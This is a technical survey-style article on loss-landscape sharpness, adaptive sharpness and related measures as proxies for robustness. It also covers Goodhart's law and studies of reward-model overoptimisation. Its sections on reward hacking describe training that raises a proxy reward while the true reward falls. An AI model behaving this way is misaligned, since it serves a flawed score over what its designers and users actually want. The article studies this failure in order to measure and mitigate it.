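# Sharpness and local complexity of the loss landscape as proxies for robustness

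## Loss landscapes, distribution shift and Goodhart's law

A neural network's loss landscape is its error, or loss, as a function of its parameters, with the data held fixed. Some researchers propose that the shape of this landscape near a trained model indicates how robust the model is. A model in a flat or simple region should, they argue, keep working when its inputs shift, when someone changes its weights, or when training optimizes hard for an imperfect score. The proposed measures are of sharpness and local complexity. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the parameters move by a set amount, and flatness is its opposite. Local complexity covers both the learning coefficient (roughly, how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as one tolerates less loss) and linear-region density (how many pieces of a piecewise-linear network lie near a given input). Researchers dispute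 whether any of these measures tracks robustness, especially to distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

### The landscape near a minimum

A network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts them to lower the training loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data.

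Suppose the network had only one parameter, $w$. The loss would then be a curve, $L(w)$, and the gradient would be its slope. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves $w$ a little way downhill and comes to rest at a minimum $w^*$, where the slope is zero and the curve rises on both sides. Near that point the curve is close to a parabola,

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

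where $h$, the second derivative, is the curvature. Take two minima with the same loss, one with $h=1$ and one with $h=100$. Moving $w$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in the one case and by 0.5 in the other. The training loss and the gradient are identical at the two minima, so anyone who looks only at those will miss the difference.

With many parameters the gradient becomes a list of slopes, and the single number $h$ becomes the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, write the loss near a minimum $\theta^*$ as

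$$L(\theta) = L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

which is the same parabola in many dimensions. Curvature now depends on direction. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, describe it through the eigenvalues of the Hessian: a large one marks a direction in which the loss climbs steeply, a small one a direction in which it hardly changes. Nobody can draw such a surface for a real model, so researchers plot slices. They pick a random direction $\delta$, move the parameters a distance $\alpha$ along it, and plot $L(\theta+\alpha\delta)$ against $\alpha$. Both groups study curvature mainly for the sake of training, because it caps the step size (on the one-parameter parabola, gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds $2/h$). Robustness is a further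 use for the same quantity.

The parabola is sometimes a poor approximation, because it assumes that the loss rises in every direction. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) therefore describes trained models as lying along extended valleys rather than at the bottom of isolated bowls. The shape of the landscape also depends on which loss one plots. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted pass-or-fail benchmark scores and found a basin, a region where performance stays nearly constant, with a sudden drop at its edge. When they plotted likelihoods for the same kind of model, the surface was smooth.

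Minima with equal loss can differ in curvature. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) illustrates this with Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test problem whose four minima all have a value of zero but different curvatures. The paper argues that curvature can reflect the complexity of the function a network has to fit, so a sharp minimum is not necessarily a defect.

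### Four disturbances

"Robust" means something different for each kind of disturbance that a model may face.

| Disturbance | What changes | What a robust model does |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution shift | The inputs, because conditions in use differ from those in training | Keeps its accuracy on the new inputs |
| Adversarial inputs | Single inputs, which someone alters slightly in order to cause errors | Answers the altered inputs correctly |
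| Changed weights | The parameters, through noise or further training | Performs as it did before |
| Stronger optimisation of a flawed target | The parameters, as training drives an imperfect score higher | Keeps doing well at what its designers wanted |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, defines natural shift as a transformation of the original test distribution into a new one that leaves the task and the criterion of success unchanged, such as camera noise or a change in lighting. Adversarial inputs are a separate problem with their own tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the EU AI Act, lists the benchmark WILDS for natural shift and RobustBench for adversarial attacks.

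Even within natural shift, robustness can be measured in two ways. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests models that predict the paths of moving objects, scores "quality" against a naive baseline and "stability" against the same model trained and tested without the shift. A classifier that falls from 60% to 58% accuracy is more stable than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but most users would prefer the one at 80%. A landscape measure might track only one of these scores.

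Similarly, a model can be robust to random changes in its weights but fragile to changes chosen to do damage. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and concluded with 99% confidence that at a small noise scale over 90% of random directions leave its score on a safety benchmark intact. They then searched for the most damaging direction, and moving the weights a short distance along it ruined every capability they tested.

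Of the four disturbances, only a change of weights is literally a movement across the loss landscape, which is defined for fixed data. When the inputs change, whether by accident or by attack, the parameters stay the same and the landscape itself changes shape. Stronger optimisation does move the parameters, but the harm appears on a different surface, the one defined by the designers' intended objective. A claim that a flat region protects against shifted inputs therefore needs an argument connecting changes in weights to changes in inputs. Several such arguments exist, but they rest on assumptions that can fail.

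### Goodhart's law

A separate literature studies stronger optimisation of flawed targets. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control it. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In machine learning, the measure is the proxy reward, the score that training optimises in place of the true reward, which is the outcome the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the true reward to fall.

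*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The true acceptability of the answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward, which also counts a spurious feature that is strong in the rare answer, is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but is highest for the rare answer, which is the least acceptable.

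In this example, best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With a single draw, the expected acceptability is 0.74. With four draws it rises to 0.84, because four draws usually include the good answer and seldom the rare one. With a hundred draws, the rare answer turns up 87% of the time and expected acceptability drops to 0.47. The average proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64.

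*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal diverge. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with basketball. Height is the proxy and skill is the goal, except in the causal example, where skill is the proxy and height is the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. For example, height is a noisy proxy for basketball ability, and a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player in the league, who may be much shorter. Selection still improves the goal, but by less than the proxy score implies. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an option 4 points above average on the proxy will on average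 be only 2 points above average on the goal.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height tends to go with basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship can fail. The proxy may be an approximation that was only accurate over the observed range, or the world may work differently beyond some boundary.

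*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that tall people play basketball well, but practising basketball will not make them taller. Merely selecting people by their skill would not produce this error. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with different aims, such as a hopeful player who lies about his height because he knows scouts look at it.

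*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that its regressional variant does not resemble what the original law was about. For the landscape question, the useful distinction is between a proxy that merely stops being useful and one that does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that which occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Where very large errors are common enough, optimising the measure can damage the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which the correlation between the two fades to zero and more optimisation is useless, from a strong regime, in which it turns negative. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so they are only a guide to real reward models.

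### The reward-model study of 2022

The standard experimental demonstration is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model is then trained to raise the reward model's score. Measuring the harm directly would have taken a great many human judgements, so the researchers replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models of the GPT-3 generation against the proxies, using best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy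 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, peaked, and fell. To describe the curve they measured how far the model's distribution of answers had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and took the square root, $d$. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

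with separately fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ formula is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, where all the benefit of optimising has gone. Having fitted it on data up to $n=1{,}000$, they tested it at $n=60{,}000$, and the prediction held. That is better evidence than most fitted curves can offer.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation, and more preference data also helped. The size of the model being trained made little difference, with the gold score peaking at almost the same KL divergence at 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Penalising movement away from the initial model, the usual remedy, worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

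They also asked which variant of Goodhart's law was at work. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise cannot explain a falling gold score, because under it the true reward always rises with the proxy. They expect that extremal Goodhart explains most of the fall, but the experiment did not isolate it. On this account, the answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on as optimisation proceeds, and its scores become unreliable. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If they are right, this type of reward hacking involves a distribution shift caused by the optimisation, and the reward model is the part that fails.

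The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the study leaves out any gap between what people label and what they want. It also did not capture adversarial Goodhart, because the authors judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They cautioned that the fitted laws may break down for systems that can. The basic curve nonetheless now appears in textbooks, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Better Call Reward* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, applies the idea during training. It computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window and treats a fall from near 1 towards 0 as a warning sign.

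### The hypothesis and where it came from

Such a check needs the true reward, which is usually unavailable. The loss landscape is attractive because one can examine it without the true reward, the shifted data or the attacker. The central hypothesis is that a measure of the region around the trained parameters predicts how the model behaves under one of the four disturbances. Each claim of this kind needs to specify both the measure and the disturbance, because evidence that sharpness predicts tolerance to noisy weights is not direct evidence about whether the learning coefficient predicts accuracy on shifted images. Linear-region density fits the hypothesis only loosely, because it describes the neighbourhood of an input rather than of the parameters.

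This idea draws on several literatures that developed separately, rather than on a single founding paper. The oldest concerns flat minima, and *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) with the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better. That hypothesis is about performance on new data from the same source as the training data, not robustness, and even so it is contested. Kalra and colleagues note that flatter solutions generalise better in some settings and worse in others.

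In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often means landing on a sharp maximum of the proxy reward. They penalise large gradients to steer training towards flatter regions. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether the penalty prevents convergence to regions that are flat but wrong.

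Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is the source of the learning coefficient and gives a reason to take that gap seriously. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that two networks can do equally well on the training data and still generalise differently. They describe a case in which the misaligned solution lies in a broad, simple basin and the intended one lies in a narrower, more complex basin. The theory allows the broad basin to be favoured when data is limited, even though its loss is higher.

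## How sharpness is measured

The definition of sharpness does not specify which direction to move the parameters in or which units to measure the distance in. Researchers have made these choices in several ways, and which of two models counts as sharper can depend on the choice. A claim about "flat minima" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Worst-case and average-case sharpness

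Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $\delta$ a change to them, and $\rho$ (the radius) the size of the change. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss that any change of length $\rho$ or less can produce:

$$S_{\max}^{\rho}(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta).$$

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when every parameter receives independent random noise with standard deviation $\rho$:

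$$S_{\text{avg}}^{\rho}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\rho^2 I)}\, L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta).$$

The radius means different things in the two formulas. In the average case it applies to each parameter separately, so in a model with a million parameters the whole perturbation is about $1{,}000\rho$ long.

When $\rho$ is small, both measures reduce to familiar properties of the Hessian $H$. Near $\theta$,

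$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \approx g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Random noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill, so the gradient term averages to zero. The products of different parameters' noise also average to zero. Only the squares $\delta_i^2$ remain, each with mean $\rho^2$, and they multiply the diagonal entries of $H$:

$$S_{\text{avg}}^{\rho} \approx \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

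The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

For the worst case, start at a minimum, where $g=0$. Each eigenvector of $H$ is a direction in which the loss rises by half its eigenvalue times the squared distance moved. With a fixed distance to spend, the most damaging choice is to spend all of it on the direction with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$:

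$$S_{\max}^{\rho} \approx \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H).$$

The two limits can differ greatly. A model with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of zero has the same trace as a model with 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.1, but its worst-case sharpness is 1,000 times greater. A similar concentration of curvature may explain why most random changes to Qwen2.5-7B's weights did little damage, while a chosen change caused the model to fail.

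Away from a minimum, the worst-case formula also has a gradient term. This term grows in proportion to $\rho$ and the curvature term in proportion to $\rho^2$, so at a small enough radius the gradient dominates and $S_{\max}^{\rho} \approx \rho\,\|g\|$. In one dimension, the two terms are equal at $\rho = 2g/h$, where $h$ is the curvature. For a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, this radius is 0.002. The measurement mostly reflects the slope at a tenth of this radius and the curvature at ten times this radius. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove these limits for a more general definition of sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. In one of their experiments, they kept only networks with at most 1% training error to stop the gradient from dominating.

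The precaution is reasonable, because a trained network may not be at a minimum. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) report Hessian traces for two kinds of network, each trained to predict ten properties of molecules. Ten of the twenty traces are negative, which is impossible at a smooth minimum because no Hessian eigenvalue there is negative. Estimation error might explain the negative traces near zero, but probably not the one of about −8,600.

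### Estimating sharpness in a large network

Researchers cannot check every direction in a space of millions of dimensions, so they search for one that raises the loss a lot. Projected gradient ascent takes a step that raises the loss, moves the parameters back to the edge of the permitted region if they have left it, and repeats. The highest loss it finds gives a lower bound on worst-case sharpness, because a better search might find a higher one.

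Andriushchenko and colleagues used a variant called Auto-PGD, originally designed to find adversarial inputs. When progress stalls, it halves its step size and returns to the best point so far, so they didn't have to tune the step size for each model. They ran 20 steps per batch of examples. On a small image network, increasing the number of steps to 50, 100 or 200 made no visible difference.

*No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter search, with five steps of size 0.0002, to measure sharpness in image classifiers and in language models with seven billion parameters. The search could change each parameter tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by a length of at most 0.001. Five steps add up to exactly 0.001, so the search reaches the limit only if every step points the same way. Because each tensor has its own limit, a network with more tensors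 can also change more in total. Liu and colleagues therefore present their number as an empirical measure of sensitivity that mixes gradient and curvature, not as an estimate of $\lambda_{\max}$.

Average-case sharpness needs no search. One adds random noise to the weights, records the loss, restores the weights and repeats. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per batch. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* also samples 100 nearby points but averages the absolute change in loss, so decreases in loss also count as sharpness and the gradient term no longer cancels.

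One can also estimate the small-radius limits directly. For a million parameters the Hessian has a trillion entries, too many to store, but multiplying it by a vector $z$ requires only two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon z) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

for a small $\epsilon$. Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales it to length one, and repeats. The component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute size grows fastest, so the vector turns towards that direction and $z^{\top}Hz$ approaches the eigenvalue. For the trace, one draws vectors whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random and averages $z^{\top}Hz$, whose expected value is $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. These methods are free of a radius, but they describe only an infinitesimal neighbourhood.

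### The number of examples per evaluation

Processing the whole training set at every step would be slow, so researchers compute sharpness on a batch of $m$ examples and average the result over several batches. Andriushchenko and colleagues used eight batches, with $m=128$ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and $m=256$ on the much larger ImageNet.

Changing the batch size $m$ changes what worst-case sharpness measures, because each batch gets its own worst direction. Take a model with one parameter $w$ and two training examples, whose losses are $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. Their average, $w^2+1$, has its minimum at $w=0$. With both examples in one batch, the sharpness there at a radius of 0.1 is 0.01. With one example per batch, moving 0.1 in each example's worst direction raises its loss from 1 to 1.21, so the sharpness is 0.21. The two gradients cancel in the full batch but not in the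 single-example batches, so with a small $m$ the gradient term can contribute to sharpness even at an exact minimum of the training loss.

Average-case sharpness does not have this problem, because the order of averaging over noise and examples does not affect the result. A smaller sample only makes the estimate noisier.

The practical effect of $m$ is less clear. Foret and colleagues, who introduced sharpness-aware minimisation, suggested that worst-case sharpness is more informative when $m$ is small. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values of 16, 32, 64 and 128 on CIFAR-10, but sharpness barely changed. They also compared only models with the same architecture, measured on the same training examples, because changing either one changes the loss surface. By that standard, their figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used test examples.

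### The reparametrisation objection

A more fundamental difficulty is that many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this makes most notions of flatness problematic for deep networks.

The smallest example has two weights. Let a network multiply its input by $u$ and then by $v$, so that it computes $f(x)=uvx$, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is $(uv-1)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the curve $uv=1$. On that curve the Hessian is

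$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2v^2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2u^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's determinant is $4u^2v^2-4=0$, so one eigenvalue is zero, in the direction along the curve. The other therefore equals the trace, $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is 4 at $(1,1)$ and 200.02 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss to about 0.02 from $(1,1)$ and to about 1 from $(10,\,0.1)$.

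Both points compute $f(x)=x$, so they give the same output for every input, including shifted and adversarial ones, and are equally robust. Yet one is fifty times sharper than the other, and $(1000,\,0.001)$ is sharper still by a factor of 10,000. The same rescaling is possible in ordinary networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves the function unchanged, but *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that it changes all the common Hessian-based measures.

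*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* also makes a more general version of the argument. We can describe the same family of functions with different coordinates, and a suitable choice of coordinates makes any one of several equally curved minima far sharper or flatter than the rest.

Measuring the size of the low-loss region does not necessarily help. Dinh and colleagues note that under one definition, every minimum is equally flat. In the two-weight example, the region where the loss is below some small tolerance is a strip along the curve that narrows but never ends, and its area is infinite. Every minimum on the curve lies in this same strip, so the measured area is the same for all of them.

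The objection shows that raw sharpness is not enough to infer behaviour on new inputs, since that behaviour depends only on the function the model computes. Weight sensitivity is still meaningful, because adding noise of a fixed size to the weights does more damage at $(10,\,0.1)$.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues proposed a repair in 2021. In their adaptive sharpness, each weight may move in proportion to its own size. In the elementwise version the permitted changes satisfy

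$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{|\theta_i|}\right)^2} \le \rho.$$

The average-case version scales the noise in the same way. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly use a variant that limits the change to each weight separately. At their usual radius on ImageNet, 0.002, no weight may change by more than 0.2% of its value.

This removes the problem for the following reason. Suppose that multiplying each weight $\theta_i$ by a factor $c_i$ never changes the function. The permitted change to each weight scales by the same factor, so every permitted change at the old point has a counterpart at the new point that gives the same network and the same loss. The largest rise in loss is therefore equal at both points.

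In the small-radius limit, adaptive sharpness replaces each Hessian entry $H_{ij}$ by $H_{ij}|\theta_i||\theta_j|$. At $(10,\,0.1)$ the entries become $0.02 \times 100$, $2 \times 1$ and $200 \times 0.01$, all equal to 2. At $(1,1)$ they are 2 already. Both points therefore give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a largest eigenvalue of 4.

Andriushchenko and colleagues check that the same reasoning covers the main rescalings in modern image networks. In a residual convolutional network, for example, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the network's function if a normalisation step follows the layer. In a transformer, multiplying the query matrix by a constant and dividing the key matrix by the same constant doesn't change the function either, because the attention scores depend only on the product of the two matrices. Rescaling between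 layers joined by GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, preserves the function only approximately.

Elementwise scaling does not account for every symmetry. Rotating the query and key matrices together leaves the attention scores unchanged, but it mixes weights instead of rescaling them. If $u$ and $v$ in the example become two-entry vectors, with the loss $(u\cdot v-1)^2$, the adaptive version of the largest eigenvalue is 4 at $u=v=(1,0)$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees preserves their dot product but lowers this value to 2. Elementwise scaling also freezes any weight that is exactly zero, even if moving it would change the loss.

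Worst-case and average-case sharpness measure different things, even in their adaptive versions. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse a regression model whose effective weights are products, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Under simplifying assumptions about the data, average-case adaptive sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the $\beta_i^2$, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest $\beta_i^2$. Ignoring constant factors, a solution with effective weights $(1.5, 0, 0)$ scores 2.25 on both measures. A solution with weights $(1,1,1)$ scores 3 on the average-case measure and 1 on the worst-case measure, so the two measures rank the solutions in opposite order.

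### The scale of the logits

Another flaw of adaptive sharpness is that it can fall even when a classifier's predictions stay the same. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which converts the logits to probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the logits by 10 changes none of its predictions but raises the probability of each correct class, so the loss falls towards zero and sharpness falls too.

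Consider a two-class model with a single weight and one training example, whose loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the margin in favour of the correct class. The loss has no minimum at any finite weight, so the gradient term applies, and for a small radius the adaptive worst-case sharpness is

$$\rho\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z}}.$$

At $z=2$ the sharpness is $0.24\rho$. Multiplying the weight by five gives $z=10$ and lowers the sharpness to $0.00045\rho$, a factor of over 500. The model still makes the same decision on every input, because the ranking of the classes is unchanged. The protection against rescaling does not apply because the outputs change.

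Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, which Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt. Before computing the loss, they divide the $K$ logits $f_i$ by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde f_i = \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(f_j-\bar f)^2}},$$

where $\bar f$ is their mean. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.41 and become 2.83, 0.71 and 0.71. Logits of 40, 10 and 10 become exactly the same numbers, so scaling the output layer no longer affects the result.

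The network was trained on the unnormalised loss, so it may not be at a minimum of the normalised loss, and the gradient term can then return. Normalising the logits also reversed the sign of the correlation between average-case sharpness and test error for one set of ImageNet models.

### Other measures

Two further measures handle layer-wise rescaling differently, by multiplying derivatives by the weights so that the scaling factors cancel. The 2019 workshop paper had already suggested multiplying a layer's Hessian measure by the squared size of its weights. In the two-weight example, the second derivative with respect to $v$ is $2u^2$, and multiplying it by $v^2$ gives 2 everywhere on the curve.

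Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, refines this idea. It combines the traces of blocks of the Hessian with the inner products of the corresponding rows of weights. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* computes it only for the weights between the last features and the classifier, and even this takes a lot of computation.

The Fisher–Rao norm, from a 2019 paper by Liang and colleagues, can be computed without the Hessian. It multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the products, which shows how the loss responds when all the weights grow by the same percentage. If a weight doubles while the function stays fixed, its gradient halves and the product is unchanged. The norm requires a model that outputs probabilities, and it is invariant only for architectures that meet the assumptions used to derive it.

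All these measures describe the surroundings of a single point, while topological tools describe larger structure, such as separate basins and the barriers between them. The software package by Chen, Hadler and colleagues evaluates the loss on a grid that spans two to five of the top Hessian eigenvectors, then gradually raises a loss threshold. As the threshold rises, the regions below it appear at minima, grow, and merge at saddle points. A minimum's persistence is the difference in loss between it and the saddle where its region merges.

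They summarize the landscape with the saddle–minimum average distance (SMAD). To calculate it, they divide each minimum's persistence by the total range of losses, multiply the result by the share of grid points belonging to that minimum, and average over the minima. For a basin half as deep as the total range that holds a quarter of the points, the product is 0.125. Lower SMAD values mean a smoother landscape. As a check, they added skip connections to an image network, because earlier work had found that these shortcuts around layers smooth the landscape. SMAD fell about fortyfold on average, although the standard deviation of the results without skip connections exceeded their mean.

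SMAD can disagree with curvature. During one language model's pre-training, SMAD fell between steps 20,000 and 40,000 as several irregularities in the plotted surface merged into one basin, but the Hessian trace rose. However, SMAD's extra information comes from a very thin slice of the landscape. An 11-by-11 grid needs 121 loss evaluations, whereas a five-dimensional grid with the same spacing needs 161,051. Because the grid's axes come from the ordinary Hessian, rescaling the weights can also change which slice it covers.

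| Measure | What it perturbs | What leaves it unchanged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | All weights, in the most damaging direction found | Rotation of the parameter space, but not rescaling of layers | One gradient per search step; 5 to 20 steps per batch in the studies above |
| Average-case sharpness | All weights, with random noise | Rotation, but not rescaling of layers | One loss evaluation per sample; about 100 per batch |
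| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | An infinitesimal move in the direction of greatest curvature | Rotation, but not rescaling of layers | About two gradients per iteration |
| Hessian trace | Infinitesimal moves in random directions | Rotation, but not rescaling of layers | About two gradients per random vector |
| Elementwise adaptive sharpness | Each weight in proportion to its size | Rescaling of weights that preserves the function | As for ordinary sharpness |
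| Adaptive sharpness with normalised logits | The same, with a modified loss | The same, and scaling of the output layer | As for ordinary sharpness |
| Fisher–Rao norm | All weights by the same percentage | Layer-wise rescaling, in suitable architectures | Gradients only |
| Relative flatness | The weights of one layer | Layer-wise rescaling | High: traces of many Hessian blocks |
| SMAD | Weights on a grid along two to five Hessian eigenvectors | Multiplying the loss by a constant, but not rescaling of layers | Exponential in the number of directions |

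## Why a flat minimum might be robust

Researchers have offered four main arguments that a flat minimum should do well on new examples. They offered them mostly to explain generalisation to data from the same source as the training data, and the arguments may not fully apply when the source changes.

### New data as a shifted surface

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) make the best-known argument with a drawing they call hypothetical. It shows a training loss with a wide valley and a narrow one, and a test loss of nearly the same shape shifted slightly to one side. The test loss is still low at the bottom of the training loss's wide valley, but high at the bottom of its narrow one.

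*ZENITH* (2026), a paper on a training method, turns the picture into a formula. Suppose that the test loss at the trained weights $\theta^*$ equals the training loss a short distance $\Delta\theta$ away. The gradient at $\theta^*$ is zero, so only the curvature matters, and

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) - L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*) \lesssim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

A smaller top eigenvalue means a smaller penalty for the same displacement.

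The argument for flat minima assumes that the training and test loss surfaces have the same shape. *ZENITH* justifies this assumption by noting that training and test data come from the same distribution, so they differ only by sampling noise. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) provides some evidence for that case. It compared networks trained from the same starting weights on two different draws of the data, and found that test error stays the same along the straight line between their trained weights. A new distribution, however, can change the shape of the surface as well as its position.

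The argument also assumes that the displacement is about as long at a sharp minimum as at a flat one, which is false for the two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$. Suppose the correct test output is 1.1 instead of 1, so that the test loss is $(uv-1.1)^2$. This loss is 0.01 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, although the second point is fifty times sharper. The nearest minimum of the test loss is about 0.07 away from $(1,1)$ but only 0.01 away from $(10,\,0.1)$, and the shorter distance cancels the greater curvature.

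Keskar and colleagues supported their picture with experiments on six networks, training each with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches containing a tenth of the training data. The large-batch solutions were 9 to 220 times sharper, and their test accuracy was lower in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. However, the network with the smallest drop in accuracy had the second-largest increase in sharpness. When they tried remedies such as data augmentation, the accuracy gap narrowed but the large-batch solutions stayed relatively sharp, so sharpness was probably not the whole cause.

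### Fewer bits

The oldest of the four arguments concerns description length. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with similarly low error. The exact weights do not matter within such a region, so one can describe the network with less precision.

In their scheme, the sender starts with the interval of values a weight may take and repeatedly halves it, writing one bit each time to record which half contains the weight. The sender stops when the remaining interval fits inside the weight's tolerance. If weights range from −32 to 32, a weight that may be off by 0.5 needs at most 7 bits, and one that may be off by only 1/128 needs up to 13. A thousand weights would need at most 7,000 bits at the first tolerance and up to 13,000 at the second. Apart from a constant, the total is $-\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i$, where $\Delta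 w_i$ is the tolerance of weight $i$.

The argument then relies on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to describe together with its errors on the data. A model that needs many bits may have memorised noise. This step works only if the world is fairly simple. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber concede that if all target functions were equally likely, no algorithm could be expected to generalise better than one that merely reduces training error. They also assume that the training set is informative about the test set.

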